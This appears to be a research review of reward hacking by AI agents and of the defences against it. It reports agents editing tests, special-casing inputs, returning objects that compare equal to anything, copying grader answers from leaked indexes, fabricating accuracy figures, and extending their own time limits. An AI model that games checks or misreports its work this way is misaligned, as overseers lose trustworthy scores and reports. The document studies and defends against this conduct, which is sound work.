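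A hash check is unreliable if the agent can tamper with the program that runs it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a training system for agents, assumes that an agent with full administrative rights controls everything inside its sandbox, including any such program. The system therefore keeps reference answers on an outside server and brings hidden tests into the sandbox only for grading. *CORAL* (2026), a framework in which several agents search for better solutions, keeps its grading code in a private directory that the agents cannot read or change, though they can submit solutions and see the scores.

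Tests described as hidden may still be accessible to the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines a run on SWE-bench Pro in which the agent was supposed to repair a connection fault in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The agent's container included both the correct solution and the hidden tests. The agent ran the tests, confirmed that its changed files matched the correct ones byte for byte, and submitted the known fix.

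### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking ordinary coding tasks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. They instruct the agent to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any solution that passes therefore counts as a cheat, and the pass rate is the exploit rate. Most experiments require someone to decide whether a passing solution is honest, but this design mostly avoids that decision.

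ImpossibleBench has two versions of each task. The one-off version changes the expected answer of a single test. If a function should return 2 for some input, the changed test requires 3. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. The benchmark uses 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, where an agent has to work across many files.

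The agents cheated often on the SWE-bench tasks when they had full access to the tests. The table gives the cheating rates for the one-off version, along with each model's most common method.

| Model | Cheating rate | Most common method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | Special-casing |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | Editing the tests |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | Editing the tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | Editing the tests |
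| o3 | 39% | Special-casing |

GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, so a single rate doesn't describe a model's behaviour in general. On SWE-bench, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so they probably didn't cheat mainly because the programming was too hard. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code even to cheat.

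The behaviour persists in newer models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran 120 impossible coding episodes per model in September and October 2026, and GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its episodes. The same model had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. Asking a model what it would do is evidently much less reliable than observing what it does. Later experiments with audit records, such as *Truthgate* (2026), also use impossible tasks for this reason.

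### When a pass might not be a cheat

The claim that every pass is a cheat depends on the changed tests being valid. A language model wrote the changes, and Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench ones by running the known correct solution and an empty one against each. Both should fail, so the researchers removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that let either pass.

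This check can't detect a broken test file, because a broken file fails every solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, found many test files that did not compile, crashed when loaded, or lacked a file they needed. It excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks (about 16%) and 66 of 348 conflicting ones (about 19%). The original scoring counts an agent that repairs a broken test file and then passes as a cheat, though a developer might welcome the repair. If the harness restores the original file before scoring and that file doesn't compile, no solution can pass. Some of the apparent benefit of read-only tests could come from tasks like these.

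One published example is debatable for another reason. The task is to fix an error message so that it names a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The original test looks for the attribute's name in the message, and the added test looks for the property's name. A message that mentioned both would pass both tests and arguably be helpful. Such problems make the exact percentages less certain, but the transcripts still contain many plain cases of cheating.

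Even with perfect tests, the cheating rate on impossible tasks would not predict how often an agent cheats on ordinary ones, where it can succeed honestly and often does. On an impossible task, an agent that doesn't cheat can only fail or stop. The benchmark is better suited to comparing defences on the same tasks, as Zhong and colleagues do in their experiment on test access.

### Full access, read-only tests and hidden tests

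The agents in this experiment worked on the impossible SWE-bench tasks under three conditions. They could read and edit the tests, only read them, or not see them. In the read-only condition, the harness reverted any changes to the tests before scoring. Zhong and colleagues ran the same conditions on the original, possible tasks to measure how each affected ordinary performance.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on original tasks |
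|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | High |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Read-only tests can lower a model's cheating rate more when it cheats mainly by editing the tests. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time with full access, and more than 79% of its cheats involved editing the tests. If those runs had all failed instead, its rate would have dropped to about 10%. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time but used a wider range of methods. Three methods that don't involve editing the tests each accounted for more than 14% of its cheats, or over 42% together. If each cheat has only one label and GPT-5 kept using those methods as often under read-only tests, it would still cheat on at least 23% of the tasks.

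These are rough estimates. They combine a cheating rate from one harness with a breakdown pooled across two, and a language model did the labelling. They also leave out agents that switch to another method after finding their edits have no effect, which would raise both figures.

The cheating rate counts only cheats that pass, so it can fall under read-only tests even if agents try to cheat just as often. If an agent edits a test and the harness reverts the edit, the agent fails the task and isn't counted as cheating. This is the right outcome for someone who needs a trustworthy score, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with other files also needs to know about the attempt, which the score doesn't record.

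### Why special-casing survives a read-only test file

Think of the tests as a list of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with expected answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$. A program $f$ passes if

$$f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Making the file read-only fixes the $x_i$ and $y_i$ but does not restrict $f$, which the agent writes. Let $g$ be the program that the specification describes. In a one-off task, one expected answer $y_j$ differs from $g(x_j)$, so $g$ fails. A program that returns $y_j$ for $x_j$ and agrees with $g$ on every other input will pass, and the agent only needs to read the test to write it.

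The same applies when all the tests are correct. A program that stores the $n$ expected answers passes every test, whatever it does with other inputs. Codex did much the same with its verse numbers. The lock ensures that the program was run on the developer's tests, but the developer still has to find out whether it works on other inputs.

Conflicting tasks are harder to cheat on without editing the tests, because their tests require two different answers for the same input and no ordinary function can give both. Some agents wrote code that kept track of earlier calls and changed its answer. Others returned an object that counted as equal to whatever the test expected. Neither method changes the test file.

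*ImpossibleBench* describes one such run. GPT-5 had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites, and a test required one value to equal two different strings. The agent wrote a sound implementation, noticed the contradiction and reported that it would not modify the tests. Its submission scored zero. After five failed attempts with the correct solution, it wrapped the value in an object that compared equal to any string, and every test passed. The agent never broke the rule against editing tests, so enforcing that rule would have made no difference.

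Allowing several submissions with feedback also helped agents cheat, about as much as it helped them with honest work. Averaged over all the models, it raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### What hiding the tests costs

Hidden tests stop this kind of special-casing because the agent can't write code for an input it doesn't know about. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of the few solutions that still passed seem to have been general enough to handle an unexpected test. Those passes are hard to call cheating, since the agent had no test to exploit.

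Agents perform worse on the original tasks when they can't see the tests. A likely reason is that the tests contain details missing from the written request, such as the exact wording of an error message. The agent has to guess these details, and a sensible guess may still fail.

However, some of the lost passes may have come from cheating. When Zhong and colleagues read passing runs that a monitor had flagged on the original tasks, they found most involved cheating, including edits to tests and special-casing. Hiding the tests would turn at least some of those passes into failures, so the fall in the pass rate overstates the loss of legitimate solutions by an unknown amount. Measuring the actual loss would require checking the passing solutions in each condition for cheats and comparing only the legitimate ones.

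Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where feasible. Hiding them is the stronger defence for a final score, but it is less practical in everyday programming, because developers usually want an agent to run the tests and fix what fails. Read-only tests keep that feedback, but the agent can still write code that special-cases them.

### Instructions and a permitted way to stop

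Changing the prompt can reduce cheating as much as changing the file permissions, but less predictably. All the prompts told the agent not to modify the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

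Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human worked better for some models. Zhong and colleagues found that this option cut cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In the standard setup, an agent that reported a flawed test got a failing score and another turn. This may have led some agents to cheat after initially refusing, as seems to have happened in the Django run.

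In a later experiment on real software projects, three newer agents completed between 40% and 100% of runs that a read-only file should have blocked, depending on the model and the type of file. Explicit instructions to stop and report reduced this to zero. However, an agent that is allowed to stop may give up on a task it could have finished. In *ImpossibleBench*, the resulting drop in performance on the original tasks was fairly small.

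## Experiments on hardened environments and resource budgets

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, but most real jobs have an honest solution that takes more work than a shortcut. Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark, published in May 2026, to measure how often agents take the shortcut when an honest solution exists. It also compares four defences, separately and together, on the same tasks.

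### Tasks with an honest solution and a shortcut

The tasks come from four families. Data-pipeline tasks involve cleaning event logs and training a model on them. Log-forensics tasks involve searching large service logs for the cause of a fault. Performance tasks require making a program faster without changing its results, and reconstruction tasks require rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. The harness can assign a step on its own or link several into a chain, with each step using files from the one before. In a chain, the harness recomputes hashes of the earlier outputs, so a forged file fails even if its format is right.

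The agent has 15 minutes and can use a command line, Python and file tools, but it has no network access. The harness logs the agent's commands and every file the agent reads or writes. After the run, a grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct results, and for some steps it uses data that the agent never had. A separate set of fixed rules searches the log for exploits. The prompt does not mention cheating or monitoring.

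In the log search described earlier, the agent that copied the grader's answers was OpenAI's o3. Extracting the request identifiers from the 50-megabyte log takes about eight tool calls, but o3 found the grader's index and copied them from it in two. The answer was correct, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. When the sandbox no longer contained the index, o3 solved the same task honestly, which shows that it was able to do the work without the shortcut.

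The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Their exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each rate is based on about 275 scored steps and chains, so a model with no observed exploits could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%. Skipped steps made up 31% of all exploits and leakage 24%. Newer agents may behave differently, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the rates.

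DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mostly on worked examples. V3's exploit rate was only 0.6%, which is too far below R1-Zero's to be chance, though their training also differed in other ways.

The breakdown by task family is less reliable. Each family has ten instances of six steps, or 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. But the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%, so they can't be simple shares of the runs that Thaman describes.

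### Four hardening measures

The ordinary environment resembles a typical public benchmark, with grading scripts and metadata close to the files the agent needs. Thaman hardened it in four ways.

Reduced file access gives the agent only a read-only folder of inputs, a folder for its answer and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. It also removes the grader's metadata and the decoy files from the sandbox. Randomized outputs make intermediate results harder to fabricate by changing the file names in each task or adding a one-off code that must reappear in later files. Hardened boundaries keep the grader outside the sandbox, protect the harness and task description from edits, and reject any answer that departs from a strict format. Step verification ties each output to its input, for instance by recomputing an intermediate result or requiring a log from a tool that the agent can't modify.

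| Condition | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% | |
| Randomized outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The 6.5% rate is higher than the unweighted average of the 13 models' rates (4.6%), so the hardening comparison apparently used a different mix of runs.

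The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 there were to remove. Some exploits must therefore run into more than one measure. If the four measures worked independently, the share of exploits left would be

$$\frac{5.2}{6.5}\times\frac{4.4}{6.5}\times\frac{4.1}{6.5}\times\frac{3.8}{6.5}\approx 0.20,$$

which gives an exploit rate of about 1.3%. The measured 0.8% is slightly better, so there is no sign of a large blind spot that all four share. But the experiment didn't test pairs or leave out one measure at a time. A developer who can afford only two or three of the measures can't tell from it which to drop.

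The success rate fell only slightly in the hardened environment, from 83.2% to 82.8%, and the difference could easily be chance. This is encouraging because copied answers can be correct, so blocking exploits could have cut the rate by several points. The honest success rate was between 76.7% and 83.2% in the ordinary environment, depending on how many of the exploiting runs also had correct answers, and between 82.0% and 82.8% in the hardened one. The effect of hardening on honest success was therefore somewhere between a loss of about one point and a gain of about six.

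A bigger concern is that the rules may have missed some exploits. They detect known patterns, so the measured rate would fall even if hardening pushed agents towards an unfamiliar exploit. Thaman read 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size can't rule out misses in as many as 6% of unflagged runs, which is nearly the exploit rate in the ordinary environment.

### Longer chains

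Agents exploited longer chains more often. The exploit rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Five-step chains averaged 8.1%, compared with 2.3% for chains of the same length built from much smaller tasks.

Some increase is unavoidable, because a longer chain gives an agent more chances to use an exploit, and one exploit is enough to mark the whole chain. If each step carried an independent 1% risk, the share of chains containing an exploit would rise steadily, from 2.0% at two steps to 4.9% at five, without a jump. Thaman's explanation for the jump is that agents can check their own work in the first four steps of every family, but the grader assesses the fifth on data or limits that they can't reproduce. If this explanation is right, held-out tests make agents take shortcuts more often, because the agents can't tell whether honest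 work will pass.

The explanation is plausible, but the data are limited. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so there were 65 five-step chains in all, and the 8.1% that were exploited amount to about five. That is too few to establish the claim in the benchmark's analysis that the jump occurs in all four families.

### Harder versions of the same tasks

Each step also has a hard version. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, and every model's exploit rate was higher on the hard tasks.

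| Model | Success, overall | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
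| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant on their own, but all thirteen comparisons showed an increase, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman concludes that agents exploit more often when honest work becomes complicated relative to the shortcut. Developers therefore can't assume that a near-zero exploit rate on easy tasks will hold on difficult ones.

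The hard versions tightened the time and memory budgets, but they also used two to ten times as much data and added decoys, hostile inputs, stricter formats and more hidden checks. Any of these changes could have raised the rate of reward hacking. The decoys in particular cast doubt on the claim that the available exploits stayed the same. The reduced-access policy lists decoys among the evaluation-related material that agents should not be able to reach, so adding more may have given agents more opportunities to cheat.

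The time limit may have contributed to some exploits. In one run, R1-Zero invented a model's accuracy figures instead of training the model, and cited "time constraints" in its reasoning as the excuse. Models that expose their reasoning gave some explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits. But the longer excerpts in the benchmark's appendix are reconstructions of recurring patterns, not transcripts, and an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

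### What a fixed budget makes comparable

None of the four hardening measures is a budget, and budgets do a different job. Write $S(m,b)$ for the score that method $m$ reaches with resources $b$. If an agent changes both the method and the resources, the difference in score splits into two parts:

$$S(m',b') - S(m,b) = \big[S(m',b') - S(m,b')\big] + \big[S(m,b') - S(m,b)\big].$$

With a fixed budget, $b'=b$, so the last bracket is zero and the whole difference comes from the method, apart from noise. The result holds only for that budget, because a training recipe that performs better than another at five minutes may perform worse at five hours.

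A cap on a single resource lets the agent use more of another. An agent with only a time limit can use more processors. A limit on steps restricts how long an agent can explore the harness, but one step can launch a script that runs for hours. A memory limit stops a program from becoming fast by storing a huge table of precomputed results. The benchmark's performance family includes a step that reruns the optimized program under a memory cap, which serves as a second success criterion.

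Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, fix several resources at once. In their system, a research agent writes benchmark tasks and solver agents attempt them. The research agent is meant to write hard tasks, so it does better when the solvers score lower. Every solver gets 4 processors, 16 gibibytes of memory and 24 hours per task, and a separate container grades its work. Li and colleagues do this to keep scores comparable from one round to the next. Fixing the limits also prevents the research agent from making its tasks look harder by giving the solvers too little memory. The research agent could still write tasks that nobody can solve, so the harness first runs the agent's own reference solution and requires a score of at least 0.9.

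How a harness scores unfinished runs matters as much as the limit. Thaman counts a timeout as a failure. If a harness instead excluded timed-out runs from the average, an agent that solved 60 out of 100 tasks and let the other 40 time out would score 100%.

### No clean test of budgets alone

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only an enforced budget and measured the exploit rate. Several come close in different ways.

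*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) varied the time limit per attempt for agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 on 29 machine-learning engineering tasks. Average performance per attempt improved steadily as the limit rose. When agents could split six hours across several attempts and keep the best, the benefit of longer attempts levelled off at about three hours. Even agents told to use up to twelve hours finished well before that on average. The experiment did not compare exploit rates.

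*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* also measured cheating, but varied the pressure only through the wording of prompts. Five models worked on impossible coding tasks after a neutral prompt, a prompt about repeated failure or a threat of shutdown. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a follow-up, telling the agents that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes. The same models had responded to pressure in written dilemmas, where each step up in pressure raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40%. These results don't show how a real deadline affects cheating, since the prompts didn't reduce the agents' time or memory.

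A tighter budget leaves an agent less time to find an exploit, but it also makes honest work more likely to run out of time, so the net effect could go either way. In o3's log search, the shortcut took two calls and the honest solution took eight, so a limit of five calls would have blocked only the honest solution. To measure the net effect, someone would have to run the same tasks, with the same checks and files, with time limits of, say, 5, 15 and 60 minutes, and count both honest successes and exploits.

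### Agents that change the limit

An agent can exploit the budget itself. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports an early case in an automated research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The same system had very little sandboxing, and its use of other resources also grew out of control. In one run, the agent's code relaunched the system, and the number of processes grew until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both incidents look more like bad programming than attempts to raise a score. Caps on processes and storage limit the damage in either case.

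Agents also interfere with timing when they are scored on it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 had reward hacked tasks involving time or other measurements. Thaman mentions that report and describes similar behaviour in the benchmark's performance tasks, which had the highest exploit rates overall. The grader scores those tasks on its own timing and uses a time reported by the agent only as a consistency check.

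### Timing the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) ran into the problem again with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100 graphics processors, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Autoresearch instead fixes the training time and tries to lower the loss.

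In early versions of METR's task, agents tried to cheat on both quantities. METR doesn't say how often, so this shows only that agents attempt such exploits. It then divided the task into protected files and one file that the agent may edit, which builds the model and contains the training loop. A protected runner controls the clock, so the agent's code can't report its own elapsed time. When that code requests a validation check, the runner pauses the clock until the check is done. Before starting the clock, the runner also confirms that the model is untrained, because an agent could otherwise load an already trained model and record almost no training time.

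In METR's version, the agent's code also returns the model's raw predictions on a fixed set of text, and a protected program calculates the loss from them, so the agent can't simply report a loss of 3.28.

METR's design may still have gaps. The agent's training loop calls the runner directly, so the two seem to run in the same process, and file permissions don't protect a process's memory. The clock is also paused while the agent's code produces the predictions. A harness that times work this way has to make sure no training happens during the pause, or run the clock from outside and count all the time used.

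### Which parts of a limit have to be outside

A time limit restricts nothing if the agent's code reports the time used or can edit the limit, because the agent can then make any amount of work satisfy it. Keeping the limit in a separate file, as autoresearch does, is not enough if the agent's code decides when to stop. The incidents at Sakana and METR suggest that the harness has to control four parts of a limit.

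| Part of the limit | How an agent's code can defeat it | What the harness has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The number | Raise it | Store it outside the workspace |
| The clock | Control the timer or report a shorter time | Measure the time itself |
| The interval | Do the work while the clock is off | Check the starting state and time all the work |
| The processes | Start one that the limit doesn't cover | Count and stop them all together |

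The same reasoning applies to memory, tokens and money. A program that the agent can't alter has to count what the agent uses and stop the agent when it reaches the limit.

Training offers a partial substitute. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares eleven ways of rewarding agents that receive a stated budget. Penalizing overspending improved compliance and the share of tasks solved within budget, compared with both untrained models and models trained only to succeed. A fixed penalty generally gave the best compliance, while a penalty that rose along an S-shaped curve most often gave the most successes within a particular budget. Such training is useful for agents that should plan their spending instead of being cut off partway through a task. But an agent trained this way earns the same reward whether it spends less or makes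 the counter show less spending, so the counter has to be outside its reach during training as well.

An enforced limit can still leave the agent some choice. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an autonomous research system in which the coding agent sets the timeout for each program it runs, up to a ceiling that it can't raise. The agent can give a slow statistical model more time but can't remove the limit, whereas the agent in Sakana's system could. Separate hard limits cap storage.

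### What accurate timing leaves open

Once METR had secured the clock, it let agents work on the speedrun for five days, each with up to $10,000 to spend on model calls and computing. Experiments on 32 graphics processors accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

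To compare these results with human work, METR estimates the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. The estimate is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, assuming that a 1% speedup costs $2,500 in human labour. If the human cost were $1,000, the estimates would drop to $120 and $160. Measuring budgets in dollars makes it possible to compare very different resources, but the result depends heavily on the assumed prices.

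METR also discarded earlier runs that started from an old record, because the models appeared to know later improvements from their training data. File permissions and budgets cannot prevent this kind of leakage. Starting from a newer record avoided this leakage, as far as METR could tell by asking the models what they knew.

Some of the valid speedups were still questionable. One solution stopped training at the first check that touched the target loss. Another stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both were timed correctly and stayed within the limits. METR regards them as attempted reward hacking because they were tailored so closely to the target loss that they would be of little use elsewhere. The contest's maintainer considered some of the underlying techniques reasonable but rejected these versions as brittle. The maintainer judged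 that changes worth keeping made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

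## Experiments with planted shortcuts and hidden tests

METR needed an expert to decide which speedups were worth keeping. Experimenters can rely less on such judgements if they plant a shortcut themselves. They then know what the shortcut is and where it stops working, so they can check whether an agent took it.

*BAITBENCH*, published in August 2026, does this in a setup modelled on autoresearch, with one editable solution file, a read-only evaluator, a time budget and an instruction to log experiments. Even so, two LLM judges classed an average of 57.1% of the solutions as reward hacking across 1,258 runs by seven agents.

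The constraints don't block these exploits because the exploits are in the data. Each task has 50 numeric features and a target to predict. The agent gets 80% of the rows for training and the other 20% as a public test set, which the evaluator uses for scoring. The experimenters then score the final solution on a held-out split where the shortcut doesn't work.

### Looking up a target instead of predicting it

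In the entity-overlap task, several rows come from the same entity, such as a user or a device, and have nearly the same features. A row with features $x$ from entity $e$ has the target

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are the same for every entity, so an agent can learn them. The offset $b_e$ is random for each entity and unrelated to the features. Each entity contributes four rows to the training set and one to the public test set.

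Suppose one device has a learnable part of 2.0 and an offset of 1.5. Its four training targets are 3.3, 3.7, 3.6 and 3.4, and its public test target is 3.6. An agent that has learned $\beta$ predicts 2.0 and is off by 1.6. An agent that averages the device's training targets predicts 3.5 and is off by 0.1. But this method can't be used for a new device, which has no training targets to average. If the new device's true value is −3.0 and the program predicts the overall average of zero instead, it is off by 3.0.

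About 40% of the variance in the targets comes from the learnable part, 40% from the offsets and 20% from noise. If the total variance is 1 and the agent has enough data to learn $\beta$, the typical errors (root mean square) are roughly as follows.

| Method | Error on public test | Error on new entities |
|---|---|---|
| Learn $\beta$ from the features | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average the entity's training targets | 0.50 | 1.00 |
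| Average for known entities, use $\beta$ for new ones | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The 0.50 is $\sqrt{0.2+0.05}$, where 0.2 is the noise variance in the test target and 0.05 is the noise variance in the average of four training targets. The method in the last row does no harm on new entities, but its public score still overstates its quality. For a company that will mostly serve existing customers, it would be the best of the three. Whether the lookup counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where the developer plans to use the model.

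In the near-duplicate task, which has no entity labels, each public test row has four near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. Copies are typically about 0.15 apart in the 50-dimensional feature space, while unrelated rows are about 10 apart, so the copies are easy to find. Copying the target of the nearest training row gives an error of zero. A regression that doesn't exploit the copies can't get below about 0.8, because part of each target is random and unrelated to the features.

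In the no-signal task, every label is set by a coin flip, so a good agent would report that there is nothing to learn. An agent can still raise its public score by reading the test labels or by keeping the best of many guesses.

### How often agents took the bait

Each agent did 180 runs, covering the three tasks at three dataset sizes, with ten repeats under each of two prompts. One prompt asked only for the best score, while the other added a validity rule against gains that depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or other shortcuts.

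| Agent's model | Both prompts | Score only | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

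Kimi's low rate is misleading because 99 of its 178 judged runs logged no experiments. Its rate in the other 79 runs was 46.8%.

Agents reward hacked in 82.5% of entity-overlap runs, 72.5% of near-duplicate runs and 16.3% of no-signal runs. The no-signal figure leaves out a lot of rule-breaking. Agents often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, which the instructions prohibited, but the judges counted this only if it affected the submitted solution.

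The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. But judges can agree and still be wrong. People also labelled 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were hard to classify. In the 25 cases where both the person and the judges gave a clear answer, each judge matched the person 19 times.

The held-out scores give stronger support. In the two regression tasks, the median gap between public and held-out error was 1.005 for runs labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. This gap shows that most of the flagged gains disappeared on new data, but it doesn't independently confirm the judges' labels, because the judges saw these scores.

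### A rule against shortcuts

It is debatable whether the agents in the score-only condition did anything wrong in the entity-overlap task. The instructions forbade them to use the test labels, but averaging an entity's training targets doesn't require those labels. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the model would have to work on new entities. The sample log in the instructions even lists "try target mean by group" as an ordinary experiment, which is essentially the shortcut.

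The runs with the validity rule are better evidence, because the rule explicitly mentioned entity overlap and prohibited agents from keeping any gain that depended on it. The rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 9.5 points. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, though that could be due to chance.

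The rule changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In 238 matched pairs, the agent reward hacked under both prompts and the experimenters could classify its comments on the shortcut. With the rule, the share in which it presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Developers would benefit from this only if they read the agents' reports and not just the scores.

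### Logging and reflection

A pilot experiment for *BAITBENCH* suggested that asking agents to keep a log might stop them from cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had five hours to train a small language model to do better on a set of maths problems. The prompt left out the usual rules against specific cheats, and Claude cheated in two of three runs. When the prompt also asked it to log its experiments, it cheated in none of three runs, and the trained model's average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.7%.

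Three runs per condition are far too few to establish an effect. If logging made no difference and two of the six runs involved cheating, both would fall in the group without logging one time in five by chance.

In the main benchmark, the prompt always asked agents to keep a log, and they still reward hacked in most runs. The experimenters then asked some agents to label each logged experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, explain the label briefly, and never keep an experiment they had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the reward-hacking rate was 55.6% (35 of 63) without the labelling step and 56.3% (40 of 71) with it.

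Reflection therefore had no visible benefit, though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The comparison does not repeat the pilot, because the agents kept a log in both conditions. Whether a log alone reduces cheating remains untested on these tasks. The result is also weak evidence about audit logs, because the agents wrote these logs themselves.

### Overfitting without intent

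The judges' instructions define reward hacking broadly. It includes deliberately exploiting the benchmark, but also ordinary optimization that produces a solution with a high public score and a low score on the held-out split, so an agent could reward hack without noticing.

This can easily happen in these tasks. Nearest-neighbour prediction is a textbook method that scores almost perfectly on near-duplicates. An agent that tries ten standard methods and keeps the best may choose it without knowing why it works. The smallest entity-overlap datasets have 20 entities and 50 features, so a linear regression has enough coefficients to match each entity's average target, including the offset. Even a method that ignores the entity labels can therefore exploit the overlap. This may partly explain why the rate was highest, at 70.7%, on the smallest datasets. The experimenters' explanation is that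 larger datasets make the honest signal easier to learn.

Both judges labelled 681 of the 1,258 runs, or 54%, as reward hacking. In 272 of those 681, neither judge classed the exploit as directly visible in the submitted code. A separate model read what the agents had written and found that they identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in 404 runs. Counting only those 404 as reward hacking would lower the overall rate to about 32%, and counting only runs in which the agent explicitly questioned the method's validity would lower it to 9%. Both of these rates are probably too low, since an agent can recognize a shortcut without mentioning it.

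The right definition depends on the decision it will inform. The broad definition suits a developer choosing which result to keep, who should reject an inflated score whatever the agent intended. But the 57.1% rate does not show that agents knowingly cheat more than half the time. An agent that unknowingly picks an overfitted model has made a mistake that careful human researchers also make, and it might well accept a correction.

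### Exploits that trigger an automatic flag

Another way to avoid arguments about intent is to plant an exploit that requires a particular action and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines a function $h(o,a)$ that equals 1 when taking action $a$ after seeing observation $o$ triggers a planted exploit, and 0 otherwise. A wrapper around the task handles every action, so it can compute $h$ at every step without an LLM judge. A run counts as reward hacking if $h$ is ever 1.

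One set of experiments uses text-based games such as Wordle and Battleship. The agent can browse a simulated file system, which may contain the solution, or source code with a bug that lets the agent win unfairly. In two-player games, the file system may contain the opponent's instructions, which the agent can read or change.

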